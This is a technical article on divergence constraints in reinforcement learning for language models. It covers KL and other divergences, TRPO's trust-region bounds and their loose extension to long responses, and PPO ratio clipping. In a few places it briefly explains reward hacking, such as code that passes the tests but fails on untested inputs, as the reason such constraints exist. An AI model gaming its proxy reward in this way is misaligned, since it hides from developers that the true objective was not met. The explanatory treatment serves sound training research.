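# Surrogates for divergence constraints in AI training: what they bound and what they miss

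## What a divergence constraint is and what it is for

A divergence constraint limits how far training may move an AI model from an earlier or trusted version of itself. A divergence is a number that measures how much two probability distributions over the same outcomes differ. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Divergence constraints are common in reinforcement learning, where a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, and to tune image generators.

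The intended constraint is the limit on a particular divergence that appears in the theory behind a training method. That divergence usually can't be computed exactly because it depends on every possible output, and a language model has too many possible responses for any computer to list. Training software therefore limits or penalizes a quantity that is easier to compute, such as an average over sampled responses or a ratio of two probabilities. This quantity is called the surrogate constraint. The surrogate gap is the difference between what the surrogate constraint limits and what the intended constraint would limit.

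### Policy, reward and reference

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, given the prompt. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call a policy.

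In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices and supply the score, called the reward. In mathematics and programming, a checking program often supplies the score instead. Both scores are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while the true objective stalls or falls.

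The reference policy is a fixed model that the policy should stay close to, usually the one training started from. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, written (0.5, 0.5). After some training, the policy's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1).

### Two reasons to stay close

Sampling responses takes time, so many methods draw a batch from one version of the model and then update the model several times on that batch. According to *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), plain policy-gradient methods typically use a batch for only one update, which wastes data. The version that drew the batch, as run by the sampling software, is the rollout policy. When a batch is reused, every update after the first uses responses from an earlier version of the model.

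The usual correction weights each sampled output by its probability ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy gives outputs A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, each sampled A counts 1.8 times and each B 0.2 times. For a long response, the exact weight is the product of all the token ratios, which has very high variance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the common substitute, which multiplies the response's advantage (its reward minus a baseline) by the sum of its token ratios and averages over the old data. This surrogate objective estimates the gain in reward. It is separate from the surrogate constraint, which limits how far the policy moves.

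The surrogate objective replaces a product of probability ratios with a sum, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a response consists of two independent choices between A and B, and earns a reward of 1 if the choices differ. If A and B each have probability 0.5, the mean reward is 0.5. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the mean reward drops to 0.18. The surrogate predicts no change, because in each rewarded response one ratio rises by 0.8 and the other falls by 0.8. It also predicts no change for a step to 0.51 and 0.49, but there the real loss is only 0.0002. Limiting the size of each update therefore keeps the old data informative about the update's effect. The permitted neighbourhood is called a trust region, and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) built a formal guarantee on it in 2015.

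The other reason to stay close is that the proxy reward has errors. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores mean little outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues added a divergence term partly to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the same reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and added that the term helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the term was also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged style and the term was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

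*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the divergence constraint as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a wrong proxy reward can do without correcting the reward itself. The paper also cites large reasoning runs that dropped the divergence term and trained successfully. The argument for dropping it in one of these runs was that a large departure from the initial model is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. Whether a run needs the constraint therefore depends on how much its developer trusts the reward.

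One limit cannot do both jobs. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) explain that the frozen reference policy anchors the model to its starting point, while the rollout policy supplies the current batch and the denominator of the ratio. A limit measured from the rollout policy resets with every batch. In an experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), measuring divergence from the previous iteration's policy instead of the initial one effectively weakened the regularization.

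### Four measures of the difference

The most common divergence in this field is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average log-ratio over outputs drawn from P, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the toy policy against its reference, KL is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

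Swapping P and Q changes the value of the KL divergence. Reverse KL is KL(policy ‖ reference), an average over the policy's own outputs. Forward KL is KL(reference ‖ policy), an average over the reference policy's outputs, and here it comes to 0.511. Only the written-out order identifies the direction reliably, because the names vary between papers. *TeamTR* (2026), for example, uses "reverse" for KL(old ‖ new), which puts the earlier model first.

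The order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines which changes it penalizes most. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy produces anything to which the reference policy gives probability zero, so a reverse-KL penalty rules out such outputs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Reverse KL penalizes dropping outputs much less. A policy of (1, 0), which no longer answers B, has a reverse KL of only 0.693 but an infinite forward KL.

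Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome, so it lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order of the distributions. The chi-squared divergence is the variance, under the reference policy, of the ratio of policy to reference probability. In the toy case the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2 around a mean of 1, which gives 0.64. Gibbs and Su collect these definitions in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) and warn that authors also differ on the order of arguments for chi-squared.

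The table sets the toy policy beside one that takes a single rare output from one in a thousand to one in ten.

| Divergence | (0.9, 0.1) against (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) against (0.001, 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference) | 0.368 | 0.367 |
| Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy) | 0.511 | 0.100 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.099 |
| Chi-squared | 0.64 | 9.81 |

Reverse KL barely distinguishes the two policies. Chi-squared is fifteen times larger for the one that multiplied a rare output's probability by a hundred.

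KL also differs from an ordinary distance in that the KL between the first and last policies in a series of updates can exceed the sum of the KLs of the individual updates. Suppose a policy moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) in forty updates, each of which adds 0.01 to the probability of A. No update has a KL above 0.0006 nats, and the forty KLs sum to about 0.011 nats, but the KL of the final policy from the starting one is 0.368 nats. This is why training needs a separate limit on divergence from the reference policy.

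### Three facts about KL

By the chain rule, the sequence-level KL(policy ‖ reference) is the expected sum of the token-level KLs, where the expectation is over text sampled from the policy (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). This holds because a response's probability is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For example, if a response consists of ten independent two-way choices, each with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under the policy and (0.5, 0.5) under the reference, the KL is 3.68 nats. The other measures do not add up this way. TV can never exceed 1, while chi-squared compounds to 1.64¹⁰ − 1, or about 140, in the same example. That figure is the variance of the product of the ten probability ratios, and its size explains why so few methods use the product as a weight.

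Discarding information cannot raise KL, a result known as the data processing inequality. It follows from the chain rule, which splits the full KL into the KL of the part kept plus the expected KL of the rest given that part. Neither term can be negative. For example, two toy choices together have a KL of 0.736. If we record only whether they match, the probabilities of a match and a mismatch are (0.82, 0.18) under one distribution and (0.5, 0.5) under the other, and the KL falls to 0.222.

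Pinsker's inequality is 2 · TV² ≤ KL. It holds because recording only whether an output falls in the event on which the two distributions differ most cannot raise the KL. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities a and b, the KL is at least 2(a − b)², and for this event |a − b| is the TV. In the toy case, the inequality is 0.32 ≤ 0.368. By the same inequality, a KL of 0.368 guarantees that no event, including reward hacking, has changed in probability by more than 0.429; the largest actual change is 0.4.

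### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A surrogate that is never smaller than the true divergence is an upper bound, so capping it also caps the true divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives such a bound on TV in terms of KL. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the trust region as a cap on the largest TV in any context and uses the inequality to justify constraining KL instead. If KL is at most 0.02, for example, TV is at most 0.1. Li and colleagues note that the inequality is loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens. For the rare-output policy in the table, the bound computed from KL is 0.428, while the actual TV is 0.099. A KL cap can therefore block updates that a TV cap would allow.

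Capping a lower bound on a divergence does not cap the divergence itself. The record of matching choices gave a value of 0.222 nats when the policies were 0.736 nats apart, and in other cases such a record can give zero. TV has the same weakness as a stand-in for chi-squared. The best upper bound on chi-squared in terms of TV in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) amounts to χ² ≤ 2 · TV² / q, where q is the smallest probability the reference gives any output. If q is one in a million, a TV of 0.01 guarantees only that χ² is at most 200. Vocabularies of many thousands of tokens contain many tokens that improbable.

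### Questions to ask of a surrogate

- Which divergence does it track, and in which order? A reverse-KL limit of 0.37 treats the two policies in the table alike.
- Over which inputs? Each token-level divergence belongs to one context, and someone has to choose the contexts: those the rollout policy wrote, those the current policy writes, or those that follow from a fixed set of training prompts. Behaviour on other inputs does not enter the figure.
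- Is it a worst case or an average? Li and colleagues prove that no function of the sequence-level KL can bound the largest token-level KL. Their proof puts a KL of 1 on a single context and lets that context become ever rarer, so that the average goes to zero and the maximum stays at 1.
- Does the software compute it exactly or estimate it from samples? At one position it can sum over the whole vocabulary, provided it has both models' full output. Over whole responses it can only sample. A single toy sample gives a log-ratio of either 0.588 or −1.609, and the true value of 0.368 appears only in the average.
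- Is the gradient that training follows the gradient of the stated quantity? Tang and Munos show that an estimate can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. Differentiate the sampled log-ratio with respect to A's probability and the result is 1/0.9 for A and −1/0.1 for B. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these cancel exactly, so on average this "penalty" exerts no pull towards the reference policy.

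### A cap and a penalty

A constraint in the strict sense sets a limit on divergence, so training maximizes reward subject to KL ≤ δ. Most language-model training with a reference policy has used a penalty instead, maximizing reward minus β · KL. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL, so the policy can still move further from the reference if the reward it gains exceeds the added penalty.

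*QUATRO* (2026) starts from a KL cap and converts it into a penalty using a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for constrained optimization. But the penalty coefficient β that matches a given cap depends on the reward. Under a penalty, the best policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β), as Tang and Munos state. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, A earns 1 and B earns 0, then at β = 0.455 the best policy is (0.9, 0.1), with a reverse KL of 0.368 nats. Doubling both rewards without changing β raises A's probability to 0.988 and the reverse KL to 0.627 nats, an increase of 70 percent.

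Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β by at most 2 percent at each step, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. This steers the KL towards the target but doesn't prevent it from taking other values.

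A KL penalty implies a limit on KL under favourable conditions. Moya and colleagues consider exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, with a fixed β and a reward between 0 and 1. The penalized objective then never falls below its starting value, so KL(policy ‖ reference) is at most the gain in reward divided by β. This bound limits how much the policy changes, but not whether the change favours correct answers or hacks. It also weakens quickly as β shrinks. In the toy case the gain is 0.4, so the bound is 0.88 nats at β = 0.455 and 40 nats at β = 0.01. Pinsker's inequality gives no limit on the change in probability once the KL bound reaches 2 nats.

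## The trust-region guarantee and the constraint TRPO enforces

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proved that a policy update raises the expected reward whenever the surrogate objective rises by more than a penalty that grows with the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. The paper's algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average divergence to a level the user chooses.

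### An exact formula for the change in reward

Schulman and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play video games. At each step, the policy observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the context (the prompt plus the text so far) and the action is the next token. The total reward is a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps.

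The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the old policy's usual behaviour in state s. It is the expected total reward from taking a and then following the old policy, minus V(s), the expected total reward from following the old policy throughout. The performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, uses these advantages to express the expected total reward J of a new policy:

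J(new) = J(old) + E[ Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) ], with states and actions from the new policy.

To see why it holds, we can write each advantage as the immediate reward, plus γ · V(next state), minus V(current state). Along a trajectory, the value added for each next state cancels the value subtracted one step later. This leaves the new policy's total reward minus V at the starting state, and V at the starting state averages J(old).

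The earlier example of two independent choices between A and B, with a reward of 1 if they differ, illustrates the identity. Under the old policy, each letter has probability 0.5. The first choice has an advantage of zero because either letter leaves a 0.5 chance of reward. The second has an advantage of +0.5 if it differs from the first and −0.5 if it matches. The new policy chooses A with probability 0.9 each time, so its second choice has an average advantage of −0.4 after an A and +0.4 after a B. Since it chooses A first 90 percent of the time, the identity gives 0.9 · (−0.4) + 0.1 · 0.4 = −0.32, which equals the change in mean reward from 0.5 to 0.18.

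### The surrogate keeps the old states

The identity requires states from the new policy, and nobody has sampled those yet. The surrogate objective L uses states from the old policy in their place:

L(new) = J(old) + E[ Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) ], with states from the old policy and actions from the new one.

Software can estimate L from old data with the usual probability ratios. In the example, the old policy writes A as the first letter half of the time, so the predicted change is again 0.5 · (−0.4) + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0. The surrogate correctly accounts for what the new policy does after each first letter, but it still uses the old policy's frequencies for the first letter itself.

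*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the surrogate informally as a linear approximation to the true objective, up to a constant. The two agree in value and slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. This agreement alone does not determine how small the step must be.

The same mismatch remains in current methods for training language-model agents. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that token ratios correct the choice of action at every stored history, but the histories still come from the older model. Correcting the histories too would bring back the high-variance product of ratios. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a compromise that multiplies the ratios within each agent turn. Under the same KL limits, its improvement bound for the token-by-token surrogate has an extra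 penalty for the shift in text within a turn.

### Bounding the error

Kakade and Langford bounded the surrogate's error for updates in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies. Let α now be the largest TV between the old and new policies in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage. One of their two proofs runs as follows.

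1. If two distributions have a TV of at most α, a suitable scheme for sharing random numbers makes them produce the same action with probability at least 1 − α. So picture both policies running side by side on shared random numbers.
2. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. The new policy's average can differ from zero only through disagreements, which have probability at most α and change the advantage by at most 2ε. Its size is therefore at most 2αε.
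3. At step t the two policies are in the same state unless they disagreed earlier, which has probability at most tα. Only in that case does it matter whose states the formula uses, and the difference is then at most 4αε.
4. The error at step t is therefore at most 4εα² · t. Weighting by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives the total, because Σ t · γᵗ = γ/(1 − γ)².

The result is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

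The error is quadratic in α because the policies must disagree twice, once at an earlier step to reach a different state and again at the present step for that state to matter. The error is also quadratic in the horizon because an error can appear at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and about as many earlier steps could have caused it.

Schulman and colleagues then replaced α² with the largest KL(old ‖ new) in any state, which is never smaller. The right-hand side becomes L(new) − C · KL, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)². This lower bound equals J(old) when the policy does not change, so an algorithm that maximizes the bound at every update never lowers the expected reward, as long as the advantages are exact.

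### From the theorem to the algorithm

TRPO departs from this scheme in four ways.

1. It limits the average KL(old ‖ new) over the states that the old policy visits, in place of the largest KL in any state. A limit on the largest KL would mean a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical. With an average, TRPO gives up control over any single state that the old policy rarely visits.

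2. To choose a step, it replaces the average KL with a quadratic approximation, ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ. Here Δθ is the change in the model's parameters, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how KL curves around the old policy. The approximation makes the best direction cheap to find, but it can err either way on a large step. Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the toy policy. For a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the approximation gives 0.603 nats and the true KL(old ‖ new) is 0.511. For the reverse move it gives 0.217 and the true value is 0.368.

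3. It averages over a batch of sampled states, in place of all the states the old policy could visit. The batches held 50,000 simulation steps for a swimming robot and a million for hopping and walking robots. At each sampled state TRPO computes the KL over all actions, so chance in the choice of action adds no noise. States missing from the batch have no influence, however. The advantages are also estimates from the same batch, and the theorem makes no allowance for errors in them.

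4. It replaces the theoretical penalty with a fixed radius, δ = 0.01 in all the robot and game experiments. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Schulman and colleagues used, C is 39,600ε, so a worst-state KL of 0.01 would carry a penalty of 396ε. The surrogate gain at that KL can't exceed about 14ε. The theorem therefore cannot certify a single update of this size, and an algorithm that obeyed it would take tiny steps.

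TRPO then runs a line search. It starts with the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows and shortens it until the surrogate objective has improved and the actual average KL on the sampled states is within δ. This removes the error of the quadratic approximation but leaves the other three departures in place, because the search checks the same average, on the same samples, against the same radius. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined performance.

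Schulman and colleagues tested the first departure on cart-pole, a task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy had only six parameters, and this was the only task where limiting the largest KL across states was feasible. The policy trained with that limit learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. They compared only learning curves on this one small problem, and did not report how large the largest KL became under the average limit.

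The evidence for a fixed radius is stronger. TRPO solved all the locomotion tasks, while an otherwise identical method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues claim only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

### A bound that uses the average

A later theorem gives the average a footing of its own. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound with an average divergence in the penalty and used it to limit the worst outcome of a TRPO update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a version for robots that must also obey safety limits:

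J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Ā(s) − 2γε′/(1 − γ) · TV(s) ], with states from the old policy.

Ā(s) is the new policy's average advantage in state s, and TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies there. The divergence is now an average over states that the old policy visits, so software can estimate it. But ε′ is the largest size of Ā(s) in any state, so a maximum over states survives in the other factor. Since ε′ is at most 2αε, replacing the average TV with its maximum α gives back the bound of Schulman and colleagues, including the constant 4. (*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* restates that bound with a 2, which neither proof supports.)

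Achiam and colleagues then applied Pinsker's inequality to bring in the average KL, this time in the order KL(new ‖ old). An exact trust-region update has a surrogate gain of at least zero, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. It follows that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε′ / (1 − γ)².

This bound limits how much an update can reduce performance but doesn't guarantee an improvement. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of up to 1,400ε′. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε′ is below about 0.07.

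The bound can guarantee an improvement only for very small updates. The surrogate gain is at most ε′/(1 − γ), so the penalty outweighs any possible gain once the average TV exceeds (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005. TRPO's radius allows an average TV of up to 0.07. Achiam and colleagues similarly expected their own penalty to force small steps, and they too used a fixed radius in practice.

### Rare contexts

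The rare context in the proof by Li and colleagues shows that an average KL cannot replace the maximum in the original theorem. If that context has a KL of 1 and a probability of 0.001, the average is 0.001, a tenth of TRPO's radius.

If the context stays rare, this hardly matters for the expected reward. Achiam and colleagues' penalty accordingly shrinks in proportion to p, whereas Schulman and colleagues' penalty stays at its full size. The average is misleading when the same update makes the context common. Suppose the old policy enters the context once in a thousand responses, and the update raises this to one in ten. The new policy meets this context a hundred times as often, but an average over the old policy's contexts still gives it a weight of 0.001. The change in the choice that leads into the context adds another 0.100 nats of KL(old ‖ new). Spread over a response of 1,000 tokens,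 the total is 0.0001 nats per token.

A developer may also care about rare contexts, such as harmful requests that seldom appear in the training prompts, even if they barely affect the mean reward. A small average KL gives no assurance about behaviour in those contexts.

The maximum is no easier to enforce, because it covers every context the model could reach, and a batch contains only some of them. Li and colleagues propose discarding whole responses in which any token exceeds a KL limit, but they acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the limit also holds in every reachable context. A low rejection rate is evidence that it does, but not proof.

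### The bound for language models

In language-model training, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, and discounting would reduce the credit for the tokens that led to it. Developers therefore set γ to 1, which makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the radius prescribed by the theory then shrinks to zero, so the policy cannot change at all.

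But a response has a finite length T, so the same argument gives a bound in terms of T that can replace the discounted one. The error at position t is at most four times the largest token-level TV multiplied by the context shift, which is the TV between the two policies' distributions over the text before position t. In the classical bound, the context shift grows by the largest token-level TV at every position, so the errors sum to at most 2T(T − 1) · TV². By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most T(T − 1) · KL, where TV and KL are the largest token-level values.

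The masking paper by Li and colleagues calculates a bound on the surrogate's error for a response of 4,096 tokens, a largest token-level KL of 0.0001 and a reward between 0 and 1. The bound is 1,677. For a 100-step task with the same KL, it is 0.99. To bring the bound below 1 at 4,096 tokens, the largest KL would have to be under 0.00000006.

Much of the excess comes from the estimate of the context shift. After 142 tokens, the classical estimate exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation distance. Li and colleagues derive several better estimates, and the table gives the resulting error bounds.

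| Estimate of the context shift | Growth with length | Error bound from KL | Error bound with TV also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest token TV, added up over the prefix | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same, capped at 1 | T | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| KL added up over the prefix, then converted to TV | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence of the whole response | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The third row is lower because KLs add up over a prefix and TV grows only with the square root of their sum, so the context shift grows with the square root of the position. Another bound uses the average TV at each position instead of the largest. It matches the third row when all positions change equally and is tighter when the change is concentrated in a few of them.

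The last row depends on additional assumptions. The figure of 8.2 assumes a KL of 0.01 for the whole response. If every token had the maximum KL of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41 and this bound would rise to 52. The figure of 4.1 assumes a maximum token-level TV of 0.005 and a TV of 0.05 for the whole response.

Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but even the best two figures exceed the largest possible reward. The surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to certify an improvement, and the reward can't rise by more than 1.

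At these settings, the divergence still limits how much an update can lower the mean reward. When the reward lies between 0 and 1, its mean can't change by more than the TV between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. If the token-level KL is at most 0.0001, the KL of a 4,096-token response is at most 0.41 and, by Pinsker's inequality, its TV is at most 0.45. The mean reward can then fall by at most 0.45, or by at most 0.05 under the assumed whole-response TV of 0.05. As with Achiam and colleagues' result for TRPO, this limits the loss in reward but doesn't show that the update is an improvement.

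### Worst-token and summed bounds

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* starts from an exact identity for a response of at most T tokens. Let R be the reward of a response and rₜ the probability ratio of its token t. Then

J(new) − J(old) = L′ − Δ,

L′ = E[ R · Σ (rₜ − 1) ],

Δ = E[ R · Σ (rₜ − 1)(1 − rₜ₊₁ · … · r_T) ],

where both expectations are over responses from the old policy. L′ is the surrogate gain. The error Δ comes from treating the product of all later ratios as 1. In the example with two choices, L′ is 0 and Δ is 0.32, which accounts for the whole fall in reward.

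The paper proves two limits on Δ. With ξ as the largest possible size of the reward, they give

- J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1) · (largest token-level TV)²,
- J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 4ξ · S, where S is the expected sum of the token-level TVs over a response.

The paper calls S an average because it averages over responses, but within each response S is a sum. In the two-choice example, each token has a TV of 0.4, so the first penalty is 0.64 and the second is 3.2. For long responses, the first penalty is larger. With 4,096 tokens, a TV of 0.005 at every token and ξ = 1, the first penalty is 839 and the second is 82. The paper therefore recommends the second form for long responses, and adds that it corresponds more directly to limits on individual tokens.

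The second form can never certify an improvement, however. The token-level TV is half the average of |rₜ − 1|, as the paper itself notes in another context. Since R is at most ξ in size,

L′ ≤ ξ · E[ Σ |rₜ − 1| ] = 2ξ · S.

The surrogate gain is at most 2ξ · S and the penalty is 4ξ · S, so the guaranteed change in reward is at most −2ξ · S. This is negative for every update that changes the policy on text the old policy produces. Rescaling the reward doesn't help, because ξ multiplies both the gain and the penalty. In the 4,096-token example, the gain is at most 41 and the penalty is 82. The penalty exceeds the gain because the proof replaces the TV between the two policies' continuations with its maximum, 1. This avoids the factor of T², but the bound no longer reflects that the error shrinks faster than the gain as updates become smaller.

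The first form keeps that fact and can in principle certify an improvement, but only if the largest token-level TV is below 1/(T − 1). Otherwise, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain. For 4,096 tokens, the threshold is 0.00024.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) refine the first form in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* by tracking where in the response the policy changes. A change at token t affects the context of every later token, so its weight in their bound is proportional to T − t. In a response of 4,096 tokens, the first token has a weight of 4,095 and the last a weight of zero. They also limit the average TV over every prefix of the response. If that limit is half the limit for single tokens, the penalty halves, from 839 to 419 in the example above, but it still contains the factor T(T − 1).

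### What a loose bound is good for

None of these bounds can certify updates as large as the ones developers make. The usual reply is that a bound can identify the right quantity to limit even if the limit it gives is useless. *Fibration Policy Optimization* explicitly argues that a theoretical radius of zero doesn't rule out a positive radius that keeps training stable, so developers should keep the form of the constraint and tune its size. TRPO is a precedent, since its radius of 0.01 worked on the robots without support from the theorem.

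Some experiments with language models support the reply. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. With two methods that did not limit the update, training eventually collapsed despite very low learning rates. Methods that limited the token-level TV or KL from the rollout policy stayed stable and came close to a perfect score. When the paper instead measured the KL from a recomputed version of the old policy, training collapsed again. This agrees with the bound, which uses the divergence between the new policy and the one that generated the data.

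Weighting by position also has some support. Mao and colleagues set tighter limits for early tokens and capped the average divergence of each prefix. Their method had the best average scores on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, at every model size they tried. Better scores show that the rule is useful, but it could be useful for reasons unrelated to the bound.

The limits that work are loose enough to suggest that the bound is not the only reason they work. In a further test on the 1,460 problems, the only restriction was to block updates for tokens that were in below-average responses and had already fallen in probability by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5 percent of the total, was enough to stabilize training, but a threshold of 0.8 was not. A fall of 0.5 in one token's probability means a TV of at least 0.5, which is about 2,000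 times the largest TV at which the worst-token bound could certify an improvement for a response of 4,096 tokens. The paper's explanation for the collapse is that heavily penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability can corrupt what it has learned, an effect the bound does not include.

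## Ratio clipping in PPO and in language-model training

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 successor to TRPO, clips the surrogate objective so that moving an action's probability ratio outside a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2, does not increase the objective further. It sets no explicit limit on divergence. PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps, whereas TRPO also needs curvature information. PPO has become the standard basis for reinforcement learning on language models, and some methods for image generators use the same clipping. A common variant for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps the clipping and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt.

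### The clipped objective

For a sampled action with probability ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, there are six cases:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | r · A; the gradient raises r | r · A; the gradient raises r | 1.2 · A; no gradient |
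| A negative | 0.8 · A; no gradient | r · A; the gradient lowers r | r · A; the gradient lowers r |

The gradient is zero when the policy has left the range in the direction the advantage favours. If it has left in the wrong direction, the gradient pulls it back, but only because the formula takes a minimum. Clipping alone would remove the gradient on both sides, so a bad action whose probability had risen by half would keep that higher probability. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found that PPO without the minimum failed on all their simulated-robot tasks.

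PPO's clipping does not limit the gradient that lowers the probability of a bad action when its ratio is high. If the ratio is 900, the gradient gets 900 times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1. In language-model training, differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can produce ratios this large.

### Why ratios leave the range

Once a sample's gradient is zero, that sample no longer pushes its ratio further, but the ratio can still change. All contexts share the model's parameters, so updates for other samples also affect it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range, a small enough step will move it that way. Many optimizers also carry over part of earlier gradients, which can keep a ratio moving after its sample's gradient becomes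 zero.

In a count over a million samples from benchmark tasks, the condition in the theorem held 25 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the task. On three of the robot tasks, more than 30 percent of ratios fell outside the clipping range. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task, although the range's upper limit was 1.2.

The clip also has no effect on the first gradient step with each batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the new and old policies are then identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient matches that of the unclipped objective. The size of this step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and a large step can move ratios well outside the clipping range before any clipping happens.

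Wang and colleagues tested a remedy they call rollback, which reverses the slope of the objective outside the clipping range. The reversed slope pulls a sample's ratio back toward the range, whereas clipping only stops pushing it further out. Rollback reduced the share of ratios outside the range and improved the final reward on most of the robot tasks, but it helped little on video games.

### Sampled actions and all actions

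Even if every sampled ratio stays within the clipping range, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an update changes them to 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001. If the batch contains only A in this context, the only ratio PPO computes is 1. But KL(old ‖ new) is 2.93 nats, and it grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero.

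Wang and colleagues prove the general result for policies with at least three discrete actions, and for the Gaussian (bell-curve) policies commonly used to control robots. With only two actions, the KL can still grow without limit if the sampled action was already very likely. If its probability rises from 0.9 to almost 1, the ratio is only 1.11, but the other action's probability falls to almost zero. The theorem assumes that the policy can take any probabilities, so it shows what the clip permits but doesn't show how often training produces such a case. Language models do leave most token probabilities unchecked, because long responses rarely repeat a context, so a batch usually tests only one token per context out of a vocabulary of many thousands.

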